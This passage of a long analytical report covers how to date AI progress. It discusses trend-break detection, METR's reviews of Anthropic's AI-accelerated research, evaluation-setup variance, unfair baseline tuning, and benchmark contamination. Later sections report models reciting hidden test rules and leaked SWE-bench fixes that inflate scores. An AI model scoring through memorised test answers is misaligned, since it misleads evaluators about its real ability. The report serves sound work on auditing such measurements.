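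I think Naam is right about the level. The difference in pace is smaller at 50% success, and we can't tell from this data whether progress changed speed in 2024, so Lewis's objection on that point remains open.

### How soon a new change would show up

A break in the trend is easier to find two years later than as it happens. To measure how long detection takes, Ho and colleagues simulated data in which they knew when the break occurred. They made model capabilities rise along a straight line that suddenly steepened, made benchmarks harder at a constant rate, and generated the scores that such models would get. Then they estimated the capabilities from the scores alone, fitted joined lines to the frontier, and flagged an acceleration if the later slope was more than a chosen multiple of the earlier one.

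With a realistic amount of noise, a doubling of pace was detectable within two or three months, provided that every model sped up. Noise had the largest effect on detection time. Raising it from half to four times the baseline made detection take about four times as long. Detection was 27% faster when all models accelerated than when only a quarter did. The size of the acceleration made surprisingly little difference.

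The test raised a false alarm in an average of 38% of histories with no acceleration. The rate ranged from 14% to 54%, depending on the noise and the length of the record.

Suppose there is a 10% chance that the pace really doubled in some period, and that the test never misses a doubling. After an alarm, the chance that the pace doubled rises to only 23%, or to 44% with the lowest false alarm rate. Ho and colleagues therefore recommend the test as a prompt for further investigation.

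On the real scores, the procedure put the break in April 2024, with a pace of 0.352 capability units a year before it and 0.689 after. The ratio is 1.95, just under the threshold of 2, so the procedure would not have flagged the best-known acceleration in the field.

### The pace in late 2026

In Epoch AI's September figures, the frontier has risen in nearly a straight line since September 2024, at 14 points a year. Whether progress sped up again within that period depends on where you split it. The frontier rose by 14.8 points a year from o1-mini to GPT-5 and by 14.9 from GPT-5 to Claude Fable 5, which shows no acceleration. Splitting at GPT-5 Pro instead, which came out two months after GPT-5 and scored only slightly higher, gives rates of 12.8 and 18.2, an acceleration of about 40%.

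Claude Fable 5.2 then scored 174 in November, according to Epoch AI's newsletter of 11 November 2026. The September trend line predicted about 168 for that date, with a 90% interval from 164 to 174. The model was five months ahead of the line, and its score was at the top of the interval.

Part of Fable 5.2's lead may come from re-estimation, because GPT-6 Astra's score rose three points between September and November. The whole scale may have stretched, in which case the trend line would also have moved up and Fable 5.2 would be only about two months ahead of it. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra roughly tied Fable 5.2 a week later, which makes it less likely that the score was luck but doesn't distinguish a one-time jump from a faster pace of progress.

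METR's original study noted that the doubling time for time horizons might have fallen in 2024 from seven months to between three and five, but the estimate rested on only six data points, according to *METR Time Horizons*. After METR updated its tasks in early 2026, *METR Time Horizons* put growth at about tenfold a year, compared with threefold before 2024. It forecast a return to the slower pace in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning made up a large share of spending on compute.

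The slowdown had not begun by November 2026. METR's *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure*, published on 20 November, gives a doubling time of about 3.6 months, which is still a tenfold increase a year. The best public models reached time horizons of up to 27 hours on a new, harder set of tasks.

The two measures roughly agree. At 4.5 to 5 ECI points per doubling, a pace of 14 points a year implies a doubling about every four months.

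Individual time horizons are much less certain than the trend. METR's original interval for Claude Opus 4.5 ran from under two hours to over 20, a range of three and a half doublings, or about a year of progress. An analyst who used only the last two or three models could therefore find almost any pace.

### METR's first review of Anthropic's evidence

Public scores can't show how quickly a company's best internal models are improving, or why. METR examined Anthropic's evidence on this twice in 2026.

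In May, METR reviewed part of Anthropic's February risk report. Anthropic had argued that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6, or any weaker Anthropic model, automating research. METR agreed with the conclusion but found the evidence for it inadequate.

Much of the criticism concerned a survey of Anthropic's staff. METR thought the sample was too small, the answer options too coarse and the framing poor. Its earlier research had shown how hard it is to get well-calibrated answers to such questions. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no".

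A broader fault was that the argument focused on full automation. Anthropic had overlooked that AI could speed up research a great deal while people still did part of the work.

METR would probably have rejected the conclusion on Anthropic's evidence alone. It accepted the conclusion because of evidence that emerged after the model's release, including METR's own tests and the absence of public reports that the model had automated any important field. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* notes that the report relied substantially on material outsiders could not see, such as internal test suites and monitoring.

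### Has research at Anthropic sped up?

For the second review, METR worked with Anthropic's internal data from 12 August to 29 October. It received scores for unreleased models, records of training compute and improvements in training efficiency, and internal surveys. It also interviewed about 15 staff. thezvi quotes the resulting report of 5 November at length in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*.

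METR's best guess was that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast in October 2026 as it had been between March 2024 and October 2025, at least on well-specified tasks. METR would not have been surprised if the true speedup was 1.3 times or 3 times.

The main public evidence is the AECI. METR estimated that scores on it had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval from 1.5 to 2.8. The system card for Claude Haiku 5.5 had earlier given 1.7. METR's figure was higher because it included new models that Anthropic had not yet released, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026).

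The case for a continuing acceleration rests on those extra, unreleased models. Claude Mythos Preview arrived in the middle of the period, 5.8 points above Anthropic's old trend. A straight line fitted through a year with a step of that size halfway along has a slope about 1.6 times the old pace, even if nothing else changed. So a single step could explain nearly all of the 1.7. As thezvi points out, someone who looked only at public models could still argue that progress jumped once at Mythos and otherwise kept its old pace.

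METR calls the three recent models Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that Anthropic finished training them in July, August–September and September–October respectively. Mixing training dates with release dates can distort the pace of progress. If an analyst used training dates for the new models but release dates for older ones released two months after training ended, 14 months of progress would appear to have taken 12. That alone would make a true ratio of 1.6 look like 1.9.

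METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the speed-up. It estimated that AI's help with research accounted for about 80% of the current acceleration, but stressed that this number is uncertain. If the pace has doubled, then without that help Anthropic would be moving about 1.2 times as fast as before. Other causes probably played a large part in late 2025. According to Rodriguez's summary of the findings, *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, these include hiring, new data or a research breakthrough, any of which might have started the acceleration but could not explain why it lasted.

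Employees gave much higher estimates in informal polls on the company's chat system, where users of the most capable internal model said on average that it made them about 12 times as productive. METR treated this as very weak evidence because people put little effort into their answers and one person's productivity gain does not speed up the whole company by the same amount. Interviewees told METR that AI mostly assisted researchers rather than making contributions entirely on its own.

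METR acknowledged that its overall estimate could be too high or too low. The index covers tasks with easily checked answers, so it may exaggerate the improvement. Progress between 2023 and 2025 may also have been unusually slow, which would make the recent pace look faster by comparison. But automating more of the research could speed up progress further. METR saw no sign of a bottleneck that would stop progress in the next 12 months, but its view of the possible bottlenecks had changed several times during the investigation, and it was not confident in the result.

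Readers can check even less of this than METR could. Anthropic had the right to remove non-public information from the roughly 100-page report, and it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, including most of the reasoning behind the 80% figure. Disagreements also remained within METR's own team over how to read the data, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*.

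Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, defended the cuts in a reply that ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces. McCandlish said the details were commercially sensitive and could show other developers how to go faster. McCandlish agreed that AI was speeding up the company's research but added that it was hard to say exactly by how much.

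The exact amount matters because Anthropic's safety threshold is two years of progress in one year. The company had said in August that it did not believe its models had reached that threshold, which falls well inside METR's interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Ajeya Cotra of METR thought Anthropic had already reached it, and McCandlish promised the company's own analysis within weeks.

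## Checking that the tests were run in the same way

Comparing a score from 2024 with one from 2026 gives a reliable estimate of pace only if the test was run in the same way both times, and often it wasn't. Evaluators have to choose the prompt, the software, the limits on computation and the method of marking, and they revise these choices from year to year. If the newer choices make it easier to score well, part of the apparent progress comes from the change in how the test was run.

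### How far one model's score can move

In *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning*, Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2025) ran nine small open models on mathematics problems and changed one setting at a time. One test was AIME 2024, which has 30 questions from a competition for US high-school students. Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* describes a similar experiment on programming tasks. LayerLens' *What a benchmark score actually measures* reports the results of running one model twice with the same scaffold in June 2026.

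| What changed | Model and test | Effect on the score | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing intended | Qwen3.7 Max, SWE-bench Verified | 70.6% and 72.8% | LayerLens |
| Random seed | Nine small models, AIME 2024 and similar tests | Standard deviation of 5 to 15 points | Hochlehnert and colleagues |
| Temperature (how much chance enters the choice of each word) | The same nine models | Up to 15 points | Hochlehnert and colleagues |
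| Computers used | OpenRS-1.5B, AIME 2024 | Up to 8 points | Hochlehnert and colleagues |
| Evaluation software | S1.1-7B, AIME 2024 | 17.7% and 22.2% | Hochlehnert and colleagues |
| Memory and processor limits | A Claude model, Terminal-Bench 2.0 | 6 points | Anthropic |
| Connection to the model | A MiniMax model, tau-bench | 23 points | MiniMax, cited by Epoch AI |

Chance affects scores most on the smallest tests. One AIME question is worth 3.3 points, so a single lucky answer can change how models rank. Hochlehnert and colleagues recommend averaging at least ten runs on a test of this size. Even on SWE-bench Verified, which has 500 problems, a two-point difference between runs could easily be luck.

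Some results change less when the test is rerun. Epoch AI compared developers' own GPQA Diamond scores with its reruns for a selection of top models and found no significant differences. The comparison would miss small discrepancies, because a score with a standard error of 3 points has to be off by about 6 points before the difference counts as significant.

The 23-point effect in the table comes from the API, the interface an evaluator's program uses to send requests to a model. MiniMax compared its own API with the standard format that most evaluators use. OpenAI reported a gain of up to 3% on SWE-bench Verified from using its newer API instead of the older one.

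Evaluators also have to choose a company to host an open model. Epoch AI tested the same models on GPQA Diamond through different hosts. Some hosts cut answers short, returned nothing or rejected requests when they were busy. Amazon's service did not receive the effort setting for gpt-oss, so the model performed the same at low, medium and high effort. Hosts had more trouble with newer models and tend to fix the faults over time. A score from launch week can therefore be too low, and a rerun a few months later would look like progress.

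Anthropic tested the effect of memory using Terminal-Bench 2.0, in which a model works inside a small virtual computer with a recommended amount of memory and processing power for each task. Anthropic first enforced those amounts strictly, which stopped any program that exceeded them even for a moment. It then loosened the limits in stages while keeping the model, scaffold and tasks the same.

At three times the recommended resources, infrastructure errors fell from 5.8% of tasks to 2.1%, but the score barely changed, because the model would have failed most of those tasks anyway. Removing the limit let the model install large packages and run tests that needed a lot of memory, and the score rose almost 4 points more. On SWE-bench, where the tasks need fewer resources, five times the memory added only 1.5 points. Anthropic advises readers to be sceptical of leads below 3 points unless they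 know the configurations match.

Limits on tokens, the word fragments that models read and write, can matter just as much. A model that runs out of tokens before it answers gets the question wrong. The larger gpt-oss model needs more than 32,000 tokens to take GPQA Diamond properly, and some hosts allow fewer. The same effort label can mean different limits, because evaluators define the labels differently. Princeton HAL's *SWE-bench Verified Mini* gives reasoning models from companies other than OpenAI 4,096 thinking tokens at its "high" setting.

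### Changing who marks the answers

SWE-bench Verified gives models real problems from open-source programs and marks their code with automated tests. A stricter standard is whether the program's maintainers, who decide which changes to accept, would add the code. For METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), four maintainers of three such programs reviewed 296 changes written by five AI models, without knowing whether a person or an AI had written each one.

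The maintainers also reviewed 47 human-written changes that the projects had accepted years earlier, and approved only 68% of them. METR therefore divided each model's approval rate by 68%, so a model with 34% approval scores 50%. Even after this correction, the models scored 24 points lower on average than they had with automated tests. Some of the rejected code was merely untidy, but some broke other parts of the program or didn't fix the problem.

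A constant gap doesn't change the pace of progress, but it delays the date at which models reach any given score. If scores were rising by 30 points a year, a 24-point gap would delay that date by almost ten months. METR also found weak evidence that approval rose 9.6 points a year more slowly than the automated score. The standard error was 5.5 points, and the difference shrank to 4.1 points, with a standard error of 12.1, when METR counted only models that were the best available at release.

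The models had one attempt and no feedback, whereas human programmers usually revise their work after a review. METR therefore doesn't conclude that the models were incapable of writing acceptable code.

### Changing the questions

Epoch AI released a corrected version of FrontierMath on 12 June 2026, after finding errors in 42% of the problems. It repaired 135 problems and removed 12, according to its *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)*. GPT-5.5's score on Tier 4 rose from about 35% on the old version to about 72.5% on the new one (Digital Applied, 2026), while the ranking of the models stayed much the same. An analyst who put both scores on one chart would see the score roughly double with no change in the model.

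The Epoch Capabilities Index still uses old FrontierMath scores for models that have no score on the corrected test. Epoch AI divides an old Tier 4 score by 0.60, because 40% of those problems had errors. For GPT-5.5, this raises 35% to 58%, still 14 points below its score on the corrected test. Chance may explain some of the difference, since a single run on about 40 problems has a standard error of 7 points. But if the adjustment is generally too small, the index scores older models too low and overstates the progress since then.

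The way a benchmark is run can change even when its questions stay the same. On 12 February 2026, Epoch AI upgraded its scaffold, working environment and token limits for SWE-bench Verified. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* reports that scores improved significantly. Epoch AI reran the most important models, gave the new setup its own version number and removed earlier results from the default chart. Without those steps, the chart would have shown a jump in February caused by the new setup.

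Evaluators also leave out tasks that don't run on their computers. OpenAI tested o3 and o4-mini on 477 of the 500 SWE-bench Verified problems. If a model could solve 350 of the 500 problems but none of the 23 missing ones, leaving those out would raise its score from 70% to 73.4%. The effect is usually smaller. Epoch AI leaves out 16 problems and calculated that removing them would change GPT-5 mini's score on a public leaderboard only from 59.9% to 59.8%.

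When a model is close to the limit of a test, a single task can change its result a lot. METR enlarged its task set with version 1.1, but adding or removing one task could still move the estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 from about 14.5 hours to 8 or 20, according to Joel Becker of METR in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026). The difference between 8 and 20 hours is 1.3 doublings, or nearly five months of progress at the recent pace of one doubling every 3.6 months.

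### How the date depends on the budget

The best-known case of one model tested with two amounts of computation is OpenAI's o3 on ARC-AGI-1, a set of visual puzzles in which the solver must work out a rule from a few examples. Willison (2024) reproduces the announcement of 20 December 2024 by François Chollet, a co-founder of ARC Prize, which runs the test. The model scored 75.7% within the public leaderboard's $10,000 limit and 87.5% with 172 times as much computation. GPT-4o had scored 5% earlier that year.

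In the larger run, o3 made 1,024 attempts at each puzzle, according to BusinessGhana's *OpenAI's o3 model might be costlier to run than originally estimated*. That run used 172 times as much computation as the smaller one, so if every attempt used the same amount, the smaller run made about six attempts at each puzzle. A 172-fold increase is about 7.4 doublings, so each doubling added an average of 1.6 points.

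These two scores give different dates for when AI reached 80% on ARC-AGI-1. With no limit on spending, it had done so by 20 December 2024. Within the $10,000 limit, o3 scored below 80%, so the date is when a later model reached it. Both runs passed 75%, so the budget doesn't affect the date for that threshold.

Whether the smaller run cost less than $10,000 depends on the price used. OpenAI had not yet set a public price for o3, so outsiders used another model's price. In 2025, Data Phoenix's *The newly released ARC-AGI-2 brings new challenges for reasoning models* used the price of o1-pro to estimate that the smaller run cost about $200 per puzzle. For the test set of 100 puzzles, that is $20,000, twice the limit. The larger run would have cost about $34,000 per puzzle. ARC Prize later recalculated the costs using o3-pro's price of $80 per million tokens, according to a note in its *OpenAI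 o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub*. The amount of computation in the original runs had not changed.

In the Vals.ai programming test, Claude Opus 5 scored 82% at medium effort and 89.8% at high effort. So whether it had reached 85% by its release on 24 July 2026 depends on whether high effort is allowed. Plotting scores against cost avoids having to choose one budget for every reader. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* does this, and joins each model's results at different reasoning levels with a line. It shows only systems that cost less than $10,000 to run, so a frontier taken from it applies only under that spending cap.

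Some evaluators count a question as solved if any of several attempts is right. A model that solves a question 20% of the time then succeeds with probability 1 − 0.8⁵, or 67%, when it gets five attempts. This can also change how much better a new model looks. Hochlehnert and colleagues compared two models with the models they had been built from on AIME 2024:

| | Lead with 1 attempt | With 5 | With 10 |
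|---|---|---|---|
| DeepScaleR | 9.0 points | 0.6 | 0.2 |
| S1.1-7B | 5.7 points | 10.9 | 13.5 |

DeepScaleR's training seems mostly to have made it more reliable on questions that the earlier model already solved some of the time. S1.1-7B also solved questions that the earlier model missed in all ten attempts. DeepScaleR's improvement would rank first by single-attempt scores but last by ten-attempt scores.

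### How fast the price of a fixed score falls

Comparing models at the same cost removes the advantage of spending more. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) instead holds the score fixed and measures how quickly the cost of reaching it falls.

They took token prices from Internet Archive copies of the Artificial Analysis website saved between April 2024 and October 2025, using the cheapest host for each model. The scores and the number of tokens each model used came from Epoch AI's records. Multiplying the price per token by the number of tokens gives the cost of running the whole benchmark. Price per token alone can mislead, since a model priced at $2 per million tokens that writes 20,000 tokens per question costs four times as much to run as one priced at $10 that writes 1,000.

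They then fitted this equation separately for each benchmark:

log(cost) = β₀ + β₁ × logit(score) + β₂ × t

The logit is the log-odds of a correct answer, and t is the date in years. β₂ describes how the cost changes each year for models with the same score. On GPQA Diamond it was about −1.67, so the cost fell by a factor of e^1.67, or 5.3, every year.

That factor combines better methods with cheaper hardware and smaller profit margins. Gundlach and colleagues tried to separate them in three steps:

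1. Keep only the best-value models. If an earlier model was cheaper and scored higher, leave the later one out.
2. Use only open-weight models, which anyone can download and host. Competition between hosts should keep their prices close to the cost of the hardware.
3. Remove the fall in hardware prices, which they put at 30% a year, by multiplying the remaining factor by 0.7.

The table shows how many times cheaper it became each year to reach a fixed score, with 90% intervals. The mathematics test is a mock version of AIME.

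| Models included | GPQA Diamond | Mathematics |
|---|---|---|
| Best-value models | 5.3 (2.4–11.5) | 11.7 (5.3–25.9) |
| Best-value open-weight models | 4.6 (2.2–9.6) | 4.7 (1.9–11.3) |
| The same, with hardware removed | 3.2 (1.5–6.8) | 3.3 (1.4–7.9) |
| All open-weight models, with hardware removed | 0.85 (0.4–1.7) | 1.9 (1.0–3.6) |

The paper's main estimate comes from the third row. It is that better methods make a fixed level of performance about three times cheaper each year. SWE-bench Verified had too few open-weight models for this calculation. Even for all best-value models together, the benchmark's interval ran from 0.7 to 32, which is compatible with no progress.

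The first step matters most. When Gundlach and colleagues included every open-weight model, the adjusted cost of reaching a given GPQA Diamond score appeared to rise slightly. They argue that many developers were aiming for something else, such as speed or other skills. This is plausible, but it means the figure of three applies to the models that offered the best value, not to the average model.

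The prices and scores may also come from different hosts, since the calculation uses the cheapest host's price but Epoch AI may have obtained the score through another. Some hosts run models badly, so the cheapest one might not have reached the score that the calculation assigns to it.

Costs fell much faster at the top of the range. For the highest band of GPQA Diamond scores, they fell 31-fold a year, compared with 1.7-fold for the lowest band. These rates give a rough idea of how long it takes for a result to become affordable on a smaller budget:

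wait in years = log(cost now / budget) / log(yearly price factor)

| Yearly price factor | Wait until a result costs a tenth as much |
|---|---|
| 1.7 | 4.3 years |
| 5 | 17 months |
| 10 | 12 months |
| 31 | 8 months |

A threshold date reported without a budget can therefore be uncertain by a year or more. Meanwhile, the cost of running a benchmark on new models stayed flat or rose, because developers released larger models that wrote longer answers. Part of the rise in frontier scores over this period came from extra spending.

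### What a price reveals about methods

When the price of reaching a given benchmark score falls, you can't tell why from the price alone. The developer may have trained a small model to imitate a larger one, or designed a model that uses only some of its parameters for each word. The host may have found a more efficient way to run the same model, or accepted a smaller profit. In the middle range of GPQA Diamond scores, prices dropped suddenly for proprietary models but not for open-weight ones. Gundlach and colleagues took this as a hint of competition.

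Prices are also poor evidence about a single model. Todd's estimate of Mythos Preview's size relied on its price, but a company with no close competitor can charge more for a model of any size. Token counts are better evidence because they don't depend on pricing. But even if a new model reaches the old score with a third as many tokens, each token may take more computation if the model is larger, and developers rarely publish the size.

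### When the older methods get equal tuning

Test settings are also a problem in research on methods. A researcher who proposes a new method normally spends weeks adjusting it and much less time adjusting the older method it is compared with. To find out how large the resulting error is, someone has to rerun both with equal care.

In *A Metric Learning Reality Check*, Musgrave, Belongie and Lim (2020) checked whether tests in metric learning had been run in the same way. Metric learning trains a network to place similar images close together and different images far apart. Papers in the field regularly claimed large improvements over two training methods from 2006: more than 100% over the contrastive loss and nearly 50% over the triplet loss.

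The comparisons behind those claims were often unfair. Some papers used a better network for the new method than for the old ones. One popular implementation of the old methods used only a small fraction of the available training examples, and many later papers copied its low scores without rerunning the old methods. Most researchers also adjusted their methods using results on the test images, so the final scores were too high.

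Musgrave and colleagues gave 14 methods the same pretrained network, image processing and batch size. They used half of the image classes for tuning and kept the other half for the final test. For each method, they tried 50 combinations of settings. They split the tuning classes into four parts and judged each combination by training on three parts and checking on the fourth, repeating this until each part had been used for checking. Then they trained ten times with the best settings and averaged the results.

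The table shows how often the nearest neighbour of a test image belonged to the same class.

| Image collection | Contrastive loss (2006) | Triplet loss (2006) | Best method from 2016–2019 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Birds (CUB200) | 68.1% | 64.2% | 67.7% |
| Cars (Cars196) | 81.8% | 79.1% | 85.5% |
| Products (SOP) | 73.1% | 72.7% | 76.2% |

On the bird collection, the contrastive loss beat all the newer methods in the comparison. On the other two collections, the best newer method beat the contrastive loss by 3 or 4 points, a relative improvement of less than 5%. Anyone who had used the published scores to date progress in the field would have found a steep rise, although the methods had barely improved.

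Hochlehnert and colleagues found a similar pattern in language models in 2025. Many research groups had used reinforcement learning to further train a small DeepSeek model with 1.5 billion parameters. One of them, the OpenRS project, reported gains of 10 to 15% on several mathematics tests. Hochlehnert and colleagues ran each test ten times, using the same evaluation program for every model and settings suited to each. The original model scored 28.7% on AIME 2024, and the project's Open-RS1 model scored 28.9%.

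Some gains remained. DeepScaleR, another model built on DeepSeek's, scored 37.0% on AIME 2024 and was also 8 points ahead on the 2025 questions. Models trained on solutions written by stronger models also improved, some by more than DeepScaleR. OpenThinker scored 30.5% on AIME 2024, compared with 12.3% for an ordinary version of the same base model. The study covers small open models from early 2025, so it is not evidence that the much larger reinforcement-learning runs at the leading companies failed to help.

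The same problem affects comparisons of optimizers, the rules that adjust a model's parameters during training. Papers had claimed that several new optimizers were 1.4 to 2 times as fast as AdamW, the standard one. In *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them*, Wen, Hall and colleagues (2025) compared AdamW with ten rivals on models of four sizes. For the smaller models, they adjusted each optimizer's settings one at a time until no change improved the results. For the largest, they estimated the best settings from the pattern in those of the smaller models.

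No other optimizer was more than 1.4 times as fast as a well-tuned AdamW, and the advantage shrank to about 1.1 times for models with 1.2 billion parameters. Much of the gain claimed in earlier papers came from comparing against a poorly tuned AdamW. Many of them had copied its settings from the original GPT-3 recipe, and changing only the learning rate made AdamW up to twice as fast on a small model.

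### Two comparisons to report

An analyst who can run the models should compare them twice, once with the same setup for every model and once with the best setup for each.

1. Choose one version of the benchmark and one list of tasks. If a task fails to run for one model, drop it for all of them.
2. Choose one prompt, scaffold, token limit, number of attempts and grader. Run the old and new models several times, or at least ten times if the benchmark has only a few dozen questions.
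3. Look for a better setup for each model on separate practice tasks, and try the same number of setups for every model.
4. Run each model on the benchmark again with its best setup.
5. Repeat the runs at several budgets, and record the tokens used as well as the price.
6. Publish both sets of scores with the version number of every component.

Public leaderboards often provide the first comparison. The organizers of SWE-bench run models in a single simple scaffold, number each version of the scaffold, and avoid tuning it for higher scores. CAIS's *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro* describes the same approach with a different scaffold. Developers usually publish something closer to the second comparison, but only for their new model.

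Using the same setup for every test can still favour some models or methods over others. If the scaffold relies on tools that only recent models have learned to use, old models will score below their real ability. A bare scaffold can hold back a new model whose developer trained it to work with particular tools. Musgrave and colleagues found a similar effect with batch size. When they increased it from 32 to 256 images, FastAP, which had done poorly, caught up with the other methods. Another group compared optimizers using much smaller batches than Wen and colleagues did, and got a different ranking.

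Using the best setup for each model avoids that problem, but it credits the model with improvements in the software around it. The score also depends on how hard programmers have searched for a good scaffold, and they have had years to do this with some models but only days with others.

Running both models in both setups shows how much each change contributed. Here is an example with invented scores:

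| | 2024 setup | 2026 setup |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 model | 40% | 52% |
| 2026 model | 58% | 75% |

The published scores would probably be 40% and 75%, a gain of 35 points. The new model adds 18 points in the old setup and 23 in the new one. The new setup adds 12 points for the old model and 17 for the new one. The 5 points left after subtracting 18 and 12 from 35 appear only when the new model and the new setup are used together, so no calculation can assign them to one or the other.

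Sometimes the developer has withdrawn the old model, so the top right cell has to stay empty. The analyst can still run the new model in the old setup if someone kept the old prompt, scaffold and task list. In this example, that run would show that at least 18 of the 35 points came with the new model.

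## Checking whether models were trained for the test

A comparison is unfair if one model has already seen the questions, even when the settings are identical. Three practices can raise a score without making the model better in general, and they distort the estimated date of an improvement in different ways.

- Contamination: the training data contains test questions or answers, so the model can recall an answer instead of working it out. Scores jump with the first model trained after the answers leaked.
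- Training on the test task: the developer gives the model practice on similar material, such as other multiple-choice exams. Scores jump when the practice starts, even if an earlier model would have done as well with the same practice.
- Selective reporting: the developer tests several versions and publishes the best result. A record then arrives too early, because part of the score is luck.

### Freshly written questions

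The most direct check for contamination is to write new questions of the same kind and difficulty as the benchmark's. In *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*, Zhang, Da and colleagues (2024) did this for GSM8K, the school mathematics benchmark that OpenAI released in 2021. They had people write the new set, GSM1k, without help from AI.

Each writer saw three GSM8K problems that took the same number of steps to solve, then wrote a new problem with that many steps. Other people solved the new problems without seeing the intended answers, and the researchers threw out any problem where the solver's answer differed from the writer's. Of 2,108 drafts, 1,375 passed all the checks. The researchers kept the 1,205 that best matched GSM8K in the size of their answers, because large numbers are harder for models.

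The comparison works only if the new questions are as hard as the old ones. People asked to pick the one new problem out of five were right 21.8% of the time, barely better than the 20% expected from guessing. People solved an average of 4.4 new problems in 15 minutes, compared with 4.1 old ones. Two older language models that could not have trained on GSM8K did about equally well on both sets.

The worst-affected models scored 8% lower on the new questions. Nearly every version of Microsoft's Phi and of Mistral's models scored lower, while the leading models of the time showed little or no drop. Models that were more likely to generate GSM8K's text also tended to have larger drops, which suggests memorization.

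A small gap doesn't prove that a model never saw the test, since a strong model can solve both old and new questions. Mistral Large showed no gap, although smaller Mistral models did. Zhang and colleagues thought it unlikely that Mistral had cleaned the data for only one model, so Mistral Large may have seen the test too. The gap does measure how much the score is inflated, which is what matters for dating progress. If a new model gains 15 points over its predecessor on the old questions and 9 on equally hard new ones, about 6 points of the gain come from familiarity with the old test.

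### Models that recite the test

*Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) reports larger score drops for recent models. The researchers reran MaxxBench, which Lo and Lo made by changing the requirements or starting code of 89 programming tasks from the DeepSWE benchmark.

| Model | Original tasks | Modified tasks | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 75.8% | 62.5% | 13.3 points |
| Kimi-K3.1-Pro | 83.8% | 68.0% | 15.8 points |

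Changing a task can also make it harder, so familiarity may not explain the whole drop. Kimi's lead over DeepSeek shrinks only from 8.0 points to 5.5, and chance could easily produce a change that small with 89 tasks. The results suggest both scores are too high, but they don't explain why one model beats the other.

Terminal-Bench 4.0 provides more specific evidence. One of its tasks is to write a four-part harmony in the style of Bach. The instructions give no vocal ranges, but a hidden test checks them. When the researchers asked Kimi-K3.1-Pro to list its instructions, its output included all four ranges. When it was solving tasks normally, its output included hidden rules in 9 of 63 tasks, compared with 1 of 63 for its predecessor, Kimi-K3.

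A model might know a soprano's usual range from music textbooks, and an AI judge did the counting. But in an earlier study by Schaeffer and Räuker, Kimi K3.1 kept applying a hidden rule after they edited the task to contradict it, which a sensible guess from the instructions can't explain. Some of the improvement from K3 to K3.1 on this benchmark may therefore come from recall.

Base models, which have had only the first stage of training, can leak test questions even more obviously. The researchers gave four of them a few solved examples and one test question, then let them keep writing after the answer. Baidu's ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base then wrote the next questions in the test and their answers. It reproduced 96% of the programming benchmark HumanEval this way, including a typo.

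*Benchleaking Is Accelerating* proposes an "Anti-Hack" score, which marks a model wrong on every question it recited. ERNIE's average over 20 benchmarks falls from 85.2 to 68.6, taking it from first to last of the four models. DeepSeek-V4-Flash-Base's average falls only from 78.0 to 76.5.

The Anti-Hack score is a lower limit because the model might have solved some of the recited questions anyway. Removing those questions from the test gives a rough upper limit. On GSM8K, ERNIE recited 80.1% of the questions. It scored 91.2% normally and 17.2% with the recited questions marked wrong, so it correctly answered 86% (17.2 / 19.9) of the questions it didn't recite. Its real ability is somewhere between 17% and 86%, and probably much closer to 86%, unless it had memorized many questions that it didn't recite.

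### Why developers stopped relying on SWE-bench Verified

OpenAI created SWE-bench Verified in 2024 by having experts review 1,699 problems from open-source Python programs and choosing 500. The model sees a bug report but not the tests that will check its fix. OpenAI announced in *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (February 2026) that it would no longer report scores on the benchmark. The best score had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months, and OpenAI wanted to know whether the remaining failures were due to limitations in the models.

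At least six engineers reviewed each of 138 problems that o3 had not solved consistently in 64 runs. They found serious faults in 82 of them (59.4%). Some tests required details that the bug report never mentioned. One accepted only solutions containing a function called `get_annotation`, so it rejected working fixes that used any other name. A model that solved every problem in the benchmark except these 82 would score 83.6%.

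Leaked answers help a model more when the tests are faulty, because a model that has memorized the original fix can supply details that the problem doesn't state. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one, its reasoning mentioned that a later version of the software had introduced the parameter that the hidden tests required.

Those 31 problems are worth 6.2 points, about as much as the entire six-month rise, so leaked answers could be enough to explain it. But GPT-5.2 may have guessed some of the missing details, and earlier models may have solved some of the same problems.

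OpenAI also had GPT-5 question three models for up to 15 turns about each problem. GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash all reproduced details of original fixes, and in one case Gemini did so when given only the problem's ID number. These are selected examples, so they can't show how common such recall is.

*Schrödinger's Code Repository* (2026) estimates leakage by showing models a problem's number and small pieces of the bug report, but none of the code. Every model tested showed signs of leakage on more than 65% of the problems and recalled part of the actual fix or its tests on more than 18%.

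The 18% is stronger evidence than the 65%, because models can guess some details, such as which file needs changing. *Cross-Context Verification* (2026) summarizes a 2025 study in which models named the right file up to 76% of the time on SWE-bench Verified, but also up to 53% of the time for programs outside the benchmark.

Seeing an answer in training doesn't always raise the score by much. Wu, He and colleagues (2026), in *BenchChecker*, estimated the effect in three steps:

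1. Test whether the model has seen a program's code. They give it the start of distinctive fragments and count how often it completes them exactly. If a model that had never seen the code would complete 10% of them, it would complete 8 or more out of 20 only about four times in 10,000.
2. Check whether the fix was still in the program's code at the model's training cutoff. If it was, the training data probably included it.
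3. Remove the affected problems and recalculate the scores.

On problems that take a person one to four hours, the success rates of the ten best submissions fell by more than a fifth. The effect of removing contaminated problems shrank from 40% in 2023 to 5% in 2025.
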